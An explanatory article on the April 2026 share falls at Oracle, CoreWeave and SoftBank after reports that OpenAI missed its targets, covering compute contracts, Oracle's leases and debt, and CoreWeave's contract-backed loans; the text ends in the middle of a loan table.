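# Why Oracle, CoreWeave and SoftBank shares fell when OpenAI was reported to have missed its targets, April 2026

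## OpenAI, its three partners and the terms needed to follow the story

On 28 April 2026, shares in Oracle fell 4%, CoreWeave 5.8% and SoftBank more than 9%. The evening before, US time, The Wall Street Journal had reported that OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, had missed its own targets for revenue and users ("the April report" from here on). The Nasdaq composite, a technology-heavy index, fell 0.9% on the day, according to *AI Worries Have Returned to Wall Street. Now Come Earnings*, a Journal story syndicated in Hindustan Times. Oracle and CoreWeave, which trade in New York, therefore fell much further than the market.

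OpenAI earns its money from ChatGPT subscriptions, tools for businesses, and other companies that build its AI models into their own software. Training those models and answering users takes a huge amount of computing power, which the industry calls "compute", and OpenAI rents most of what it uses. Oracle, which made its name selling database software, now also runs data centers and rents out computing power as a cloud supplier. CoreWeave's narrower business is renting out AI chips. SoftBank is a Japanese holding company, which means its main business is owning stakes in other companies. It has a small part in building data centers for OpenAI, but it matters here because it has committed more than $60 billion to OpenAI itself.

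OpenAI rents data centers because it struggled to finance its own, which it spent much of 2025 trying to build. Lenders wanted a steep premium to finance OpenAI directly and offered much better terms when a more creditworthy tenant, such as Oracle, signed the lease, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI couldn't finance its data centers*, which draws on reporting by The Information. The partners therefore did much of the borrowing, and by November 2025 they had about $100 billion of debt connected with OpenAI, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI partners amass $100bn debt pile to fund its ambitions* (2025). OpenAI itself had no debt on 31 March 2026, and its capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets such as data centers and chips) was just $46 million for the quarter, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's suspiciously clean balance sheet is about to get a hard look*.

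### Listed proxies

OpenAI isn't listed on any stock exchange, so an investor who reads bad news about it can't sell its shares that morning or bet against them in the ordinary way. The public does have a few limited ways to invest. When OpenAI (2026) announced a $122 billion funding round on 31 March, at a valuation of $852 billion, it had raised over $3 billion of that from individuals through their banks, and it was about to be included in several exchange-traded funds run by ARK Invest. But these don't give OpenAI a share price that moves minute by minute with the news.

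Traders use other companies' shares instead. OpenAI has deals with dozens of firms, but traders mainly treat Nvidia, SoftBank, Oracle, Microsoft, CoreWeave and the chipmaker AMD as "investment proxies" for it, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI-Linked Stocks Slump On Report of Startup Missing Targets*. This practice was well established by April. A basket of OpenAI-linked shares had risen about 75% since the end of 2024, while a similar basket linked to Alphabet, Google's parent, had risen more than 300%.

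Microsoft is on that list, but its shares closed up 1% on 28 April, even though OpenAI had promised it $250 billion of business. The most likely reason is that Microsoft has so much other income that a weaker OpenAI would hurt it only moderately. The two companies had also rewritten their partnership the day before, which makes the comparison with the other companies less clear. A company's shares are a good proxy for OpenAI when its ties to OpenAI are large relative to its size.

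OpenAI owes Oracle and CoreWeave payments for computing power, while SoftBank owns part of OpenAI, so disappointing results at OpenAI affect them differently. Suppose a customer has a fixed contract to pay a supplier $10 billion a year. If the customer's sales come in 10% below plan, it still owes $10 billion, and only the chance that it will be able to pay has changed. An owner can lose money even if the company makes every payment. Someone with a tenth of a company loses $10 billion as soon as the company's value drops by $100 billion. If the company does well, the owner's gains have no limit, whereas the supplier gets the contract price and, at best, more orders.

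The April report explicitly raised the kind of risk that suppliers face. According to Reuters' summary in CNA's *Oracle, CoreWeave lead AI selloff on OpenAI growth concerns*, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, had told other leaders that the company might be unable to pay for future computing contracts if revenue did not grow fast enough. Friar and chief executive Sam Altman called the claims "ridiculous", according to Estrada (2026) in *OpenAI is 'strongly positioned,' says Wedbush's Dan Ives*.

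### The terms, with one running example

A *compute contract* is an agreement to supply an AI company with computing power. A contract for $10 billion of computing power a year for five years would be worth $50 billion. In a fairly small one, OpenAI agreed in January 2026 to buy up to 750 megawatts of computing power over three years from the chipmaker Cerebras for more than $10 billion.

Under a *take-or-pay* contract, the customer pays for the capacity it reserved whether or not it uses it. A customer that reserved $10 billion of capacity for the first year but used only $6 billion's worth would still owe $10 billion. Roughly 80% of the obligations of Anthropic, OpenAI's rival, are either non-cancelable or due regardless of use, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei's $518 Billion Bet Gives AI's Infrastructure Leaders the Upper Hand* (2026).

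*Backlog* is contracted revenue that the supplier has not yet earned. After one year of the example contract, $10 billion has become revenue and $40 billion of backlog is left. Oracle reports its backlog as "remaining performance obligations", or RPO, and CoreWeave defines its own figure slightly differently. The value of backlog depends on whether the customer can pay, which is why news about OpenAI's sales can move the shares of a company whose own sales are growing.

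*Free cash flow* is the cash a business generates from its operations minus its capital expenditure. If the supplier generates $6 billion from its operations and spends $15 billion on data centers and chips, its free cash flow is minus $9 billion, and it has to cover the shortfall, usually by borrowing. When a young company loses cash this way, people call the amount its "cash burn".

Lenders can insure themselves against the supplier failing to repay by buying a *credit default swap*, or CDS. Traders quote its annual price in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) of the insured sum. At 150 basis points, insuring $10 million of the supplier's debt costs $150,000 a year. The price rises when lenders worry more, so it is a daily gauge of how safe they think a borrower is. On 28 April the price of five-year insurance on Oracle's debt reached a two-week high.

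*Annualized revenue* is the latest month's revenue multiplied by 12, so OpenAI's $2 billion a month at the end of March 2026 comes to $24 billion. OpenAI instead adds revenue from active subscriptions to a yearly projection of recent product usage, as the Journal explained in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*. For a fast-growing company, any such measure is well above what it has actually earned. OpenAI's annualized revenue topped $20 billion in 2025, according to Friar, but its revenue for that calendar year was about $13 billion.

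### OpenAI's finances in April 2026

OpenAI publishes no accounts, so nearly every figure investors had in April came from leaks or the company's own announcements. Other reporting supports the figure of $13 billion for 2025 revenue. In February The Information reported $13.1 billion from internal documents, and in June the writer Ed Zitron obtained the audited accounts, which the Financial Times verified. Zitron's article, *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, gives revenue of $13.07 billion, costs of $34 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion. Microsoft alone charged OpenAI $17.2 billion, more than OpenAI's entire revenue.

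OpenAI's cash burn for 2025 was about $8 billion, much smaller than its operating loss. Some summaries of the April report mistakenly call that $8 billion a "loss". Unlike cash burn, an operating loss includes costs that use no cash that year, such as pay in shares. Cash burn is the more useful number for a supplier judging whether it will be paid.

For 2026 OpenAI forecast $30 billion of revenue and $25 billion of cash burn, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast*, which summarizes the documents that The Information saw. The revenue forecasts had gone up since the previous round, by about 27% through 2030. The cash forecasts had got steadily worse:

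| Year | Forecast in early 2025 | Forecast in autumn 2025 | Forecast in early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | −$8bn | −$17bn | −$25bn |
| 2027 | −$20bn | −$35bn | −$57bn |
| 2028 | −$11bn | −$47bn | −$85bn |
| 2029 | +$12bn | −$8bn | −$51bn |
| 2030 | +$41bn | +$38bn | +$39bn |

Under the newest forecast, OpenAI would burn $218 billion between 2026 and 2029 before it began to generate cash. This is partly because each new user costs money to serve. The cost of running the models quadrupled in 2025, and the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing the service fell from 40% to 33%, short of the 46% target.

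OpenAI's first-quarter revenue was $5.7 billion, a figure that came out only later, in The Next Web's *OpenAI burned $3.7bn in the first quarter, The Information reports*. To reach $30 billion for the year, OpenAI needed to average $2.7 billion a month from April to December, compared with the $2 billion a month it had just announced. That target was demanding but not absurd for a company whose revenue had tripled in a year. OpenAI burned $3.7 billion in the first quarter, well below a quarter of the $25 billion forecast for the year.

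OpenAI was also in no danger of running out of money that spring. Thanks to the new funding round, it held more than $73 billion in cash and securities at the end of March, enough to cover most of the $78 billion it expected to burn from then through the end of 2027. The Decoder's *OpenAI misses revenue targets as Anthropic and Google close in* relays the April report's gloomier account that OpenAI could spend all $122 billion from the round within three years even if it hit its revenue targets, and that investors had attached conditions to parts of the money.

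OpenAI had wanted ChatGPT to reach a billion weekly users by the end of 2025, but it had about 900 million in February 2026. The Decoder had already mentioned this miss in February, before the April report, and gave a count of 910 million.

### From $1.4 trillion to $600 billion

Investors were most frightened by the cost of the computing power OpenAI said it would need. Heath Terry, an analyst at Citi, told the Journal on 28 April that clients' questions were "largely related to that $1.5 trillion number". By then OpenAI itself was using a figure of about $600 billion, but the two figures measure different things.

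The industry measures data centers by the electricity they draw, and a gigawatt is roughly the output of one nuclear reactor. By October 2025 OpenAI had announced agreements with Nvidia, AMD, Oracle and CoreWeave for more than 20 gigawatts. Its executives estimated that each gigawatt of AI computing capacity cost around $50 billion, which brought the total to nearly $1 trillion, The Decoder reported at the time. In November Altman wrote of "commitments of about $1.4 trillion over the next 8 years", in a post quoted by ITPro. Those commitments were for 30 gigawatts, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI signs $12.9 billion computing deal with Nvidia challenger Cerebras*. At $50 billion each, 30 gigawatts would cost $1.5 trillion, slightly more than Altman's figure.

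A good part of what Altman called "commitments" was not under contract. The clearest example is Nvidia's agreement with OpenAI, which was a letter of intent, a statement of what the two companies hoped to do. It covered at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems and an investment by Nvidia of up to $100 billion in OpenAI. At $50 billion a gigawatt, 10 gigawatts of computing capacity would cost $500 billion. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said in December 2025 that the companies had still not signed a final deal. The Journal later wrote that many of Altman's deals from late 2025 had "failed to materialize as originally planned".

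In February 2026 OpenAI began telling investors that it planned to spend about $600 billion by 2030 (Ghaffary, 2026, *OpenAI forecasts its revenue will top $280 billion in 2030*). The new plan covers fewer years, which explains part of the drop from $1.4 trillion. Spread evenly over eight years, $1.4 trillion is $175 billion a year, or $875 billion for the five years from 2026 to 2030. The remaining drop, from $875 billion to $600 billion, looks like a real cut, unless OpenAI had always meant to do most of the spending after 2030. Even the smaller plan averages $120 billion a year, four times the revenue OpenAI was aiming for in 2026.

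The sources disagree about whether the $600 billion was a plan or an obligation. Ghaffary describes it as planned spending, and RTÉ calls it a target. But Chivers (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly misses key internal revenue*, summarizing the April report, describes $600 billion of spending commitments that OpenAI made in 2025. The best evidence is OpenAI's financial statements, which The Information reviewed. They list around $665 billion of purchase commitments as of 31 March 2026, most of it for compute. If that is right, OpenAI had by April committed to spend about as much as it planned to spend by 2030, and in retreating from $1.4 trillion it mostly dropped plans and kept its contracts with suppliers.

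The exact number calls for some caution because in February The Information had also reported $665 billion as OpenAI's *forecast* of what it would spend on training and running its models through 2030. The forecast and the total of signed obligations could match by chance, but someone may have confused the two. The rough size is credible either way. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026), a tally by a small specialist outlet, puts OpenAI's signed compute contracts at $730.4 billion in November 2026, including about $300 billion with Oracle and $250 billion with Microsoft. OpenAI's spending plans had also grown again by then. A July presentation put the compute bill at $856 billion, according to Stan (2026) in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*.

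OpenAI can cancel part of its contracts with CoreWeave and Cerebras, which together make up $42.4 billion of AIStockWire's total. No public document gives the cancellation terms for the other $688 billion, which includes all of OpenAI's commitments to Oracle. Investors in April could therefore see roughly how much OpenAI had promised to pay Oracle, but not what it would cost OpenAI to cancel.

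## Oracle's $300 billion contract and the debt behind it

Oracle's contract grew out of Stargate, OpenAI's program for building data centers with partners. At the White House in January 2025, OpenAI promised to invest $500 billion in 10 gigawatts of American data centers over four years. By that summer, part of the first site, in Abilene, Texas, was running on Nvidia chips that Oracle had installed. On 22 July, OpenAI and Oracle announced that they would develop another 4.5 gigawatts. OpenAI's *Stargate advances with 4.5 GW partnership with Oracle* (2025) puts the total, including Abilene, at more than 5 gigawatts and over 2 million chips, but doesn't give a price.

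Three weeks earlier, Oracle had told its regulator that it had signed a cloud contract worth more than $30 billion a year from fiscal 2028, which begins in June 2027. *Oracle, Adding It Up*, Cape Fear Advisors' close reading of Oracle's filings, points out that Oracle didn't name the customer. On 10 September, the Wall Street Journal reported that the OpenAI deal was for $300 billion of computing power over about five years, starting in 2027, according to Built In's *OpenAI Signs $300B Cloud Deal With Oracle to Expand Stargate Data Centers* (2025).

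OpenAI confirmed the agreement the same day, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Oracle strike $300B cloud computing deal to power AI* (2025). Two weeks later, when the partners announced five more Stargate sites, three of them with Oracle, Fortune (2025) described the July deal as up to 4.5 gigawatts for more than $300 billion over five years. Cape Fear Advisors searched Oracle's filings and both companies' statements for the figure but did not find it. The rough size seems reliable, but the contract is not public, so outsiders don't know how much OpenAI owes each year.

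OpenAI's executives put the cost of building and equipping data centers at $50 billion a gigawatt, or about $225 billion for 4.5 gigawatts. Oracle and its partners would therefore have to spend about three-quarters of the contract's $300 billion value, most of it before OpenAI has paid them much.

### The jump of 10 September 2025

On the evening of 9 September, Oracle (2025) reported that its backlog had reached $455 billion, up 359% in a year. It had added $317 billion of that in a single quarter. Safra Catz, then chief executive, said the company had signed four multi-billion-dollar contracts with three customers. She forecast that revenue from cloud infrastructure, which means renting out computing power, would rise from $18 billion in the year ending May 2026 to $144 billion four years later. She said most of that revenue was already in the backlog.

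The next day Oracle's shares rose 36%, according to TBPN's *OpenAI signs $300B cloud computing deal with Oracle, triggering 36% stock surge* (2025). They were up more than 40% at one point, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI bets $300 billion on Oracle contract to power artificial intelligence expansion*, and peaked near $345. TBPN attributes the surge to the OpenAI deal in its headline, but Oracle's results came out before news of the deal, so many investors were probably buying because of the backlog before they knew which customers were behind it.

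Investors had pushed the shares up in a bet on future revenue rather than current profits. Oracle's revenue had grown 12% in the quarter, and its earnings per share had fallen 2%. If the $317 billion that Oracle had just added included all of OpenAI's $300 billion, the bet was largely on one customer. By mid-December the shares had fallen 44% from their peak.

### What OpenAI would have to pay

Spread evenly over five years, the $300 billion contract comes to $60 billion a year. That is more than four times OpenAI's 2025 revenue of about $13 billion and twice its 2026 target of $30 billion, and Oracle is only one of OpenAI's suppliers. The annual sum is also nearly as large as the $67 billion in revenue that Oracle expected from all its customers in the year to May 2026.

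OpenAI's annual payments should start well below $60 billion and end well above it, because data centers open one after another and Oracle earns revenue from each only once it has delivered the capacity. Oracle expects the yearly revenue from its whole backlog to rise in a similar way. It reported a backlog of $523 billion in its *Form 10-Q*, the quarterly report it files with the regulator, for the three months to 30 November 2025. Oracle expected to turn 10% of this into revenue in the next twelve months, 30% in the two years after that, 35% in the following two, and the rest later. That is about $52 billion in the first year, then $78 billion a year, then $92 billion a year. These figures cover every customer, so they are only a rough guide to OpenAI's schedule.

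Hypothetical payments of $20 billion, $40 billion, $60 billion, $80 billion and $100 billion would also add up to $300 billion. OpenAI could probably make the first payment. The last would take about a third of its revenue if it reached the $280 billion it was forecasting for 2030, and would be impossible if revenue stalled near the 2026 level. A rising schedule gives OpenAI time to grow, but most of the $300 billion then depends on growth that hasn't happened yet.

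OpenAI expected to burn $193 billion of cash from 2027 to 2029, the first three years of the contract, far more than it held in March 2026. It would therefore have to pay Oracle partly with money it had not yet raised. Raising that money would be harder if investors had begun to doubt OpenAI's growth, so the April report could hurt Oracle's shares before the first payment under the contract was due.

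### Oracle pays first

Most of Oracle's costs come before OpenAI's payments. For a typical site, Oracle signs a long lease with a developer, who borrows money to construct the building. At Abilene, the developer is the startup Crusoe, with funding from the investment firm Blue Owl Capital. During construction, Oracle orders the servers, networking gear and Nvidia chips. The chips account for most of its capital expenditure. Oracle's existing business doesn't generate enough cash to pay for this equipment, so it borrows. When the building is ready, Oracle starts paying rent and installs the equipment. It can start earning the contract revenue only after it has handed over working capacity.

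Leasing keeps Oracle's early spending down because Oracle doesn't have to buy the building and owes no rent until the building is finished. But it also commits Oracle to paying rent for many years. By 30 November 2025, Oracle had signed $248 billion of leases that had not yet started, up from about $100 billion three months earlier. Almost all were for data centers and cloud capacity, with terms of 15 to 19 years. Analysts at the credit research firm CreditSights called the disclosure a "bombshell" (Bryant, 2025, *Oracle's $248 Billion Rent is Next AI 'Bombshell'*). By the end of February 2026, the total was about $262 billion, according to Calcbench's *Oracle* (2026). None of these leases were on Oracle's balance sheet, because accounting rules add a lease only when it begins.

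Bryant's column (republished by Advisor Perspectives, 2025) puts the average rent on the $248 billion at $14.6 billion a year. That is about two-thirds of the cash Oracle's operations had generated in the previous twelve months. Oracle can afford this if its plans work out. Management expected cloud infrastructure sales of $166 billion a year by 2030, and gross margins of 30% to 40% on renting out AI computing power.

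Oracle's leases last about three times as long as its contract with OpenAI. If Oracle leases a site for 17 years and rents the capacity to a customer for five, it needs a renewal or another customer to cover the remaining 12 years of rent. If every customer's contract lasted five years, roughly $175 billion of the rent on the $248 billion of leases would still be due when those contracts ended. The true figure is lower, because about a quarter of the backlog runs beyond five years and the leases serve other customers as well as OpenAI. Alex Haissl, an analyst at Rothschild & Co Redburn, described the arrangement as Oracle "being paid for taking on lease-duration risk".

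The chips wear out or go out of date long before the lease ends. Oracle spreads the cost of its servers over six years, so a 17-year lease could outlast two sets of them. A new tenant in year six may well want new chips, and Oracle would have to pay for those before it could charge the tenant.

The effect on Oracle would depend on how OpenAI fell short. If OpenAI paid late, Oracle would still owe rent and interest on the usual dates, and would have to use its cash or borrow more. If OpenAI asked for less capacity, Oracle could cancel chip orders it hadn't yet committed to, but not leases it had already signed. In its annual report for the year to May 2025, Oracle (2025) warned that leaving a data center lease early generally means paying "significant contract termination fees". A strict take-or-pay clause would give Oracle a legal claim to the full contract price, but nobody outside the companies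 knows whether the contract has one, and the claim would be worth little if OpenAI had no cash.

At a gross margin of 30% to 40%, Oracle spends $6 to $7 for each $10 of revenue. If OpenAI paid a third less than agreed and Oracle's costs stayed the same, the contract would make roughly no profit, even before interest.

Oracle's main reply is that it could find other customers. Clay Magouyrk, one of its two chief executives, said in December 2025 that when capacity goes unused, "it very quickly gets allocated and provisioned". This was plausible at the time, since customers wanted far more AI computing power than the cloud companies could deliver. Whether Oracle could still find other customers in a crisis depends on why OpenAI was in trouble. If rivals had taken OpenAI's customers, those rivals would need more computing power and Oracle could rent it to them. If people wanted less AI than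 expected, Oracle would be looking for customers at the same time as other suppliers, and prices would fall. The April report gave some support to both explanations, because OpenAI was missing its targets while its rivals were growing fast.

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said on a podcast in November 2025 that it made no sense for Microsoft to become a host for a single AI company with a backlog of only a few years. Microsoft competes with Oracle, so he isn't a neutral judge, but it also knows OpenAI's finances better than almost any other outsider.

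Oracle's warnings became much blunter after its shares fell in April. Its 2025 annual report had mentioned the risk of overestimating demand. In the next report, published in June 2026, Oracle (2026) added that key customers might be "unable to pay", that some could be heavily in debt, and that the terms of its data center leases "typically do not align" with those of its customer contracts. Investors already had the figures behind these warnings in April.

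### What the accounts showed by April 2026

On 10 March, Oracle (2026) published its last results before the shares fell. The table combines them with the earlier filings. The lease totals for May and February are from Calcbench.

| $ billion | End of May 2025 | End of November 2025 | End of February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backlog | about 138 | 523 | 553 |
| Cash from operations, previous 12 months | 20.8 | 22.3 | 23.5 |
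| Capital expenditure, previous 12 months | 21.2 | 35.5 | 48.3 |
| Free cash flow, previous 12 months | −0.4 | −13.2 | −24.7 |
| Borrowings | 92.6 | 108.1 | 134.6 |
| Leases signed but not yet started | about 45 | 248 | about 262 |

Oracle's existing business was doing fine, with cash from operations up 13% in a year. But capital expenditure had more than doubled in nine months, and borrowings had grown by $42 billion. Analysts expected the company to spend more than $300 billion on capital projects over five years and to have negative free cash flow for about four of them, according to Bryant's column in Advisor Perspectives.

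Oracle held $38.5 billion in cash at the end of February, enough to last about a year and a half at the rate it had burned cash over the previous twelve months. Shareholders faced a longer-term risk that the revenue might not arrive in time to justify the spending.

There was very little in the accounts about how much of that revenue depended on OpenAI. American companies must disclose any customer that provides 10% or more of their revenue, and Cape Fear Advisors found that Oracle was still reporting no such customer in June 2026. But the rule covers only revenue already earned, and OpenAI's big payments don't start until 2027. No rule requires Oracle to name the customers in its backlog, and it hasn't said how much of the total is OpenAI's.

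If the whole $300 billion was in Oracle's backlog, OpenAI accounted for about 66% of the backlog in August 2025 and about 54% in February 2026. The share fell because Oracle signed other customers. In the quarter to November, Oracle added $68 billion to its backlog, which it attributed to new commitments from "Meta, NVIDIA, and others". In April, OpenAI was losing money and probably still made up more than half of the backlog.

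### Bonds, loans and a lawsuit

Oracle began borrowing heavily for the expansion in September 2025, the month its shares jumped. It sold $18 billion of bonds in one of the year's largest corporate bond sales. The bonds came in six parts, from five-year debt paying 4.45% interest to 40-year debt paying 6.10%. Oracle said the money was for "general corporate purposes", which could include capital expenditure.

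Seven weeks later, news came of another $38 billion of loans, for data centers in Texas and Wisconsin that would serve the OpenAI contract. The September bonds fell in value and began to trade at yields typical of companies with lower credit ratings, according to Insurance Journal's *Oracle Sued by Bondholders Over Losses Tied to AI Buildout* (2026). Oracle's rating was BBB, one step above the lowest investment grade. CreditSights noted in December that two of the three big rating agencies, Moody's and S&P, had it on a negative outlook, which means they may cut the rating.

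On 14 January 2026, in a New York state court, bondholders led by the Ohio Carpenters' Pension Plan sued Oracle, its co-founder and chairman Larry Ellison, and the banks that had sold the bonds (Stempel, 2026, *Oracle sued by bondholders over losses tied to AI buildout*). Oracle had told investors in the offering documents that it "may" need to borrow more. The bondholders argue that this was misleading because Oracle already knew it would need to borrow a great deal more, and that they would have demanded better terms had they known. An obvious difficulty for them is that Oracle had announced its enormous backlog earlier in the month of the bond sale, and a careful investor could have guessed that building for it would take a lot of debt. The case was still open when the shares fell in April.

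Accounts of the $38 billion differ on who borrowed it. The bondholders describe Oracle as going back to the market for the loans, whereas Bloomberg, in a report carried by Treasury & Risk (2026), describes banks providing debt for data centers "tied to Oracle". Oracle's accounts fit the second description better. From June 2025 to February 2026 it raised $44.5 billion from bonds and loans, about $43 billion of it from two big bond sales. Most of the $38 billion therefore can't have reached Oracle by then. The developers of the sites probably borrowed the money and will repay it out of Oracle's rent. If so, much more debt depends on Oracle, and through Oracle on OpenAI, than the $134.6 billion on Oracle's own balance sheet.

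By the end of January, investors wanted to know how Oracle would pay for the coming year. On Sunday 1 February, Oracle announced a plan to raise $45 billion to $50 billion during 2026. Fortune (2026) described the plan as important for the entire AI trade, not only for Oracle's investors. About half the money would come from a single bond sale. The other half would come from selling equity, including up to $20 billion of new shares sold gradually on the stock market, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Oracle to Raise Up to $50 Billion in 2026*. Oracle said it did not expect to issue more bonds that year.

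Lenders liked the plan. Oracle's debt had been "trading like junk" for weeks, but its $25 billion bond sale the next day drew record demand, according to Bloomberg Law's *Oracle $25 Billion Bond Sale Helps Ease Fears of AI Debt Wave* (2026). The equity reassured lenders because shareholders take losses first. Oracle also raised $5 billion from preferred shares that pay a fixed dividend and later convert into ordinary ones. IFR's *Oracle takes bottom-up approach to funding 2026 capex* (2026) called Oracle the first big cloud company to turn to the public equity market in the AI borrowing boom.

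Lenders still charged more than they had in September. New 40-year bonds paid 6.85%, up from 6.10%, and rates on the 20-year and 30-year bonds had risen by similar amounts. Some of the increase may reflect higher interest rates across the market. A rise of that size means a loss of about 10% for an investor who bought the 40-year bonds in September, since a bond paying 6.10% has to sell for about 90 cents on the dollar to yield 6.85%.

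The news was more mixed for shareholders. New shares dilute the existing ones, and Oracle's stock closed down 2.5% on the Monday. That weekend the Journal had also reported that Nvidia might back away from its planned investment in OpenAI. Oracle responded by saying it was "highly confident in OpenAI's ability to raise funds and meet its commitments", according to Axios' *Oracle to raise $50 billion as AI debt piles up* (2026). Companies rarely vouch publicly for a customer's credit. Oracle's management could already see, nearly three months before the April report, that doubts about OpenAI were affecting its own share price.

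### Prepayments and customers' own chips

Oracle argues that the backlog will cost it less than investors fear, because customers are starting to pay for the equipment. In March 2026 it reported that its backlog had grown by $29 billion in the quarter, mostly through large AI contracts for which it did not expect to raise any extra money. Some of these customers pay in advance, which gives Oracle the money to buy the chips, while others buy the chips themselves and have Oracle install and run them. Chips are most of Oracle's capital expenditure, so either arrangement removes its biggest upfront cost, and a customer who has already paid is much less likely to abandon the contract.

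This is a good answer for the new contracts, but the whole quarter's growth was only about 5% of the backlog. Oracle had booked most of the rest, very probably including the OpenAI contract, before it began to emphasize these arrangements. It didn't claim that OpenAI had paid in advance or would bring its own chips. Deferred revenue, where advance payments normally appear in the accounts, contributed only $250 million to Oracle's cash flow in the nine months to February.

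Later figures suggest that the change was real but gradual. In the full year to May 2026, Oracle received $4.6 billion in long-dated prepayments, which it had not reported in either of the two previous years, compared with capital expenditure of $55.7 billion. By then it counted $75 billion of its $638 billion backlog, or about 12%, as prepaid or based on chips from customers, according to Cape Fear Advisors.

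Neither arrangement shortens the leases. If a customer that supplied its own chips left after five years, it could take the chips, and Oracle would still owe ten or more years of rent on an empty building.

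## CoreWeave's contracts and the loans secured on them

Like Oracle, CoreWeave borrows to build capacity for OpenAI long before OpenAI pays for it, but CoreWeave has no older business to help cover the cost. Its revenue was $982 million in the first quarter of 2025. That March, CoreWeave (2025) announced that OpenAI would buy up to $11.9 billion of computing power, about three years of revenue at that pace. The contract runs for five years, according to BusinessWorld's *CoreWeave inks $11.9 billion contract with OpenAI ahead of IPO* (2025).

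Two extensions followed within seven months. In May 2025 OpenAI agreed to pay up to $4 billion more through 2029, according to a filing reported by Fortune. On 25 September CoreWeave (2025) announced another contract, worth up to $6.5 billion and running until 31 May 2031, which brought the total to about $22.4 billion.

Some wire reports on 28 April 2026 said OpenAI and CoreWeave had signed their $11.9 billion contract "last month", when they had signed it more than a year earlier. The mistake made it look as if OpenAI had taken on a large new commitment just before the April report.

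OpenAI also became a shareholder in CoreWeave through the first contract. On 31 March 2025, as CoreWeave went public at $40 a share, it gave OpenAI stock worth $350 million, or about 8.75 million shares. CoreWeave received no money for them, according to BusinessWorld. CoreWeave's accounts call the shares a "contract incentive", and they work like a discount of about 3%. In its prospectus for investors buying the new shares, CoreWeave put future revenue from the contract at up to $11.55 billion, exactly $350 million below the announced figure.

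The shares amounted to about 2% of CoreWeave. If OpenAI kept them all, they were worth about $950 million at $109 each, the price of some new shares CoreWeave sold privately in April 2026. That is too little to matter much to either company, so the contracts, rather than the shares, tie CoreWeave's share price to OpenAI.

When CoreWeave signed its first contract with OpenAI, its main problem was dependence on Microsoft, its largest customer in 2023 and 2024. CoreWeave told investors in its prospectus that, with the OpenAI contract included, Microsoft would provide less than half of its expected contract revenue. The contract made CoreWeave look safer at the time, although investors treated it as a danger in April 2026.

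### How a contract becomes a loan

CoreWeave pays a lot to borrow on its own credit. Unsecured bonds it sold in April 2026 pay 9.75% a year. It therefore finances much of its equipment with loans secured on the chips and on a customer's contract. These are usually "delayed draw term loans", in which lenders promise a maximum sum and the borrower takes it in installments.

One of these loans pays for equipment that serves OpenAI. CoreWeave (2025) announced it on 31 July 2025. The company can borrow up to $2.6 billion and must repay it by 21 August 2030. The interest rate is 4 percentage points above SOFR, a benchmark based on what large institutions pay to borrow dollars overnight against US government debt. OpenAI's Sarah Friar praised the loan in the announcement.

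The borrower is a subsidiary, CoreWeave Compute Acquisition Co. VII. In this kind of loan, CoreWeave sets up a subsidiary that holds the customer contract and the equipment that serves it, and draws money from the lenders as it buys and installs chips. Co. VII had drawn only $340 million by the end of 2025. By the end of March 2026 it had drawn $1.7 billion, according to CoreWeave's quarterly report.

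Once the chips are running, the customer's payments cover the interest and gradually repay the loan. CoreWeave keeps the rest. If all goes well, the lenders have their money back by about the time the contract ends, and CoreWeave owns chips that it can rent to someone else.

Including fees, the loan cost about 9% a year in early 2026. At that rate, interest and fees on the full $2.6 billion would be $234 million a year. The subsidiary must also repay the $2.6 billion out of OpenAI's payments, so a delay of even a few months would make repayment harder.

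### If OpenAI stopped paying

The subsidiary would have little other income, so CoreWeave would have to cover the loan payments. CoreWeave's *First Amendment to Credit Agreement and Parent Guarantee and Pledge Agreement* (2026) shows that the parent company guarantees this loan. At the end of March 2026, CoreWeave had $2.2 billion of freely available cash, not much more than the $1.7 billion outstanding on this one loan.

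If CoreWeave couldn't pay either, the lenders could normally seize the subsidiary's assets, including the chips. A holding company has also pledged its ownership of the subsidiary, so the lenders could take it over and look for another customer. They would lose money only if the chips, the contract and CoreWeave's guarantee together were worth less than the debt. CoreWeave's shareholders would lose money much sooner, because they depend on the cash left after the lenders have been paid.

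CoreWeave could have trouble with its lenders well before OpenAI stopped paying altogether. For a similar loan in 2026, CoreWeave agreed to keep the borrowing subsidiary's cash flow at no less than 1.35 times its debt payments. If such a subsidiary owed lenders $100 million in a quarter, it would need at least $135 million left after running costs. With $120 million, it could still make its payments but would break the agreement, and lenders could use that to demand better terms.

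CoreWeave has some protection. Nvidia, a shareholder and its main chip supplier, has agreed to buy capacity that CoreWeave can't sell to others, in a deal worth $6.3 billion that runs through 2032, according to Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Says Nvidia Cloud Contract Valued at $6.3 Billion* (2025). That is a little over a quarter of the value of OpenAI's contracts, so it would help with a partial shortfall but couldn't replace OpenAI.

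The better protection in 2026 was demand from other customers. In November CoreWeave reported that rental prices for two older generations of Nvidia chips had risen 30% to 50% in a single quarter, according to Gulf News' *CoreWeave Q3 revenue surges 168%, raises 2026 forecast* (2026). In that market CoreWeave could probably have rented OpenAI's chips to someone else quickly, perhaps for more money. As with Oracle, this protection would be much weaker if demand for AI fell across the industry.

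Lenders charge more when they trust the customer less. The table compares four of CoreWeave's loans. The March 2026 figure is for the floating-rate part of that loan.

| Agreed | Maximum | Customers behind the loan | Interest above SOFR |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | $2.6bn | OpenAI | 4 points |
| March 2026 | $8.5bn | One customer, which CoreWeave doesn't name | 2.25 points |
| May 2026 | $3.1bn | Two large customers without investment-grade ratings | 4.5 points |
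| August 2026 | $2.6bn | Customers with contracts averaging about three years | 5.5 points |

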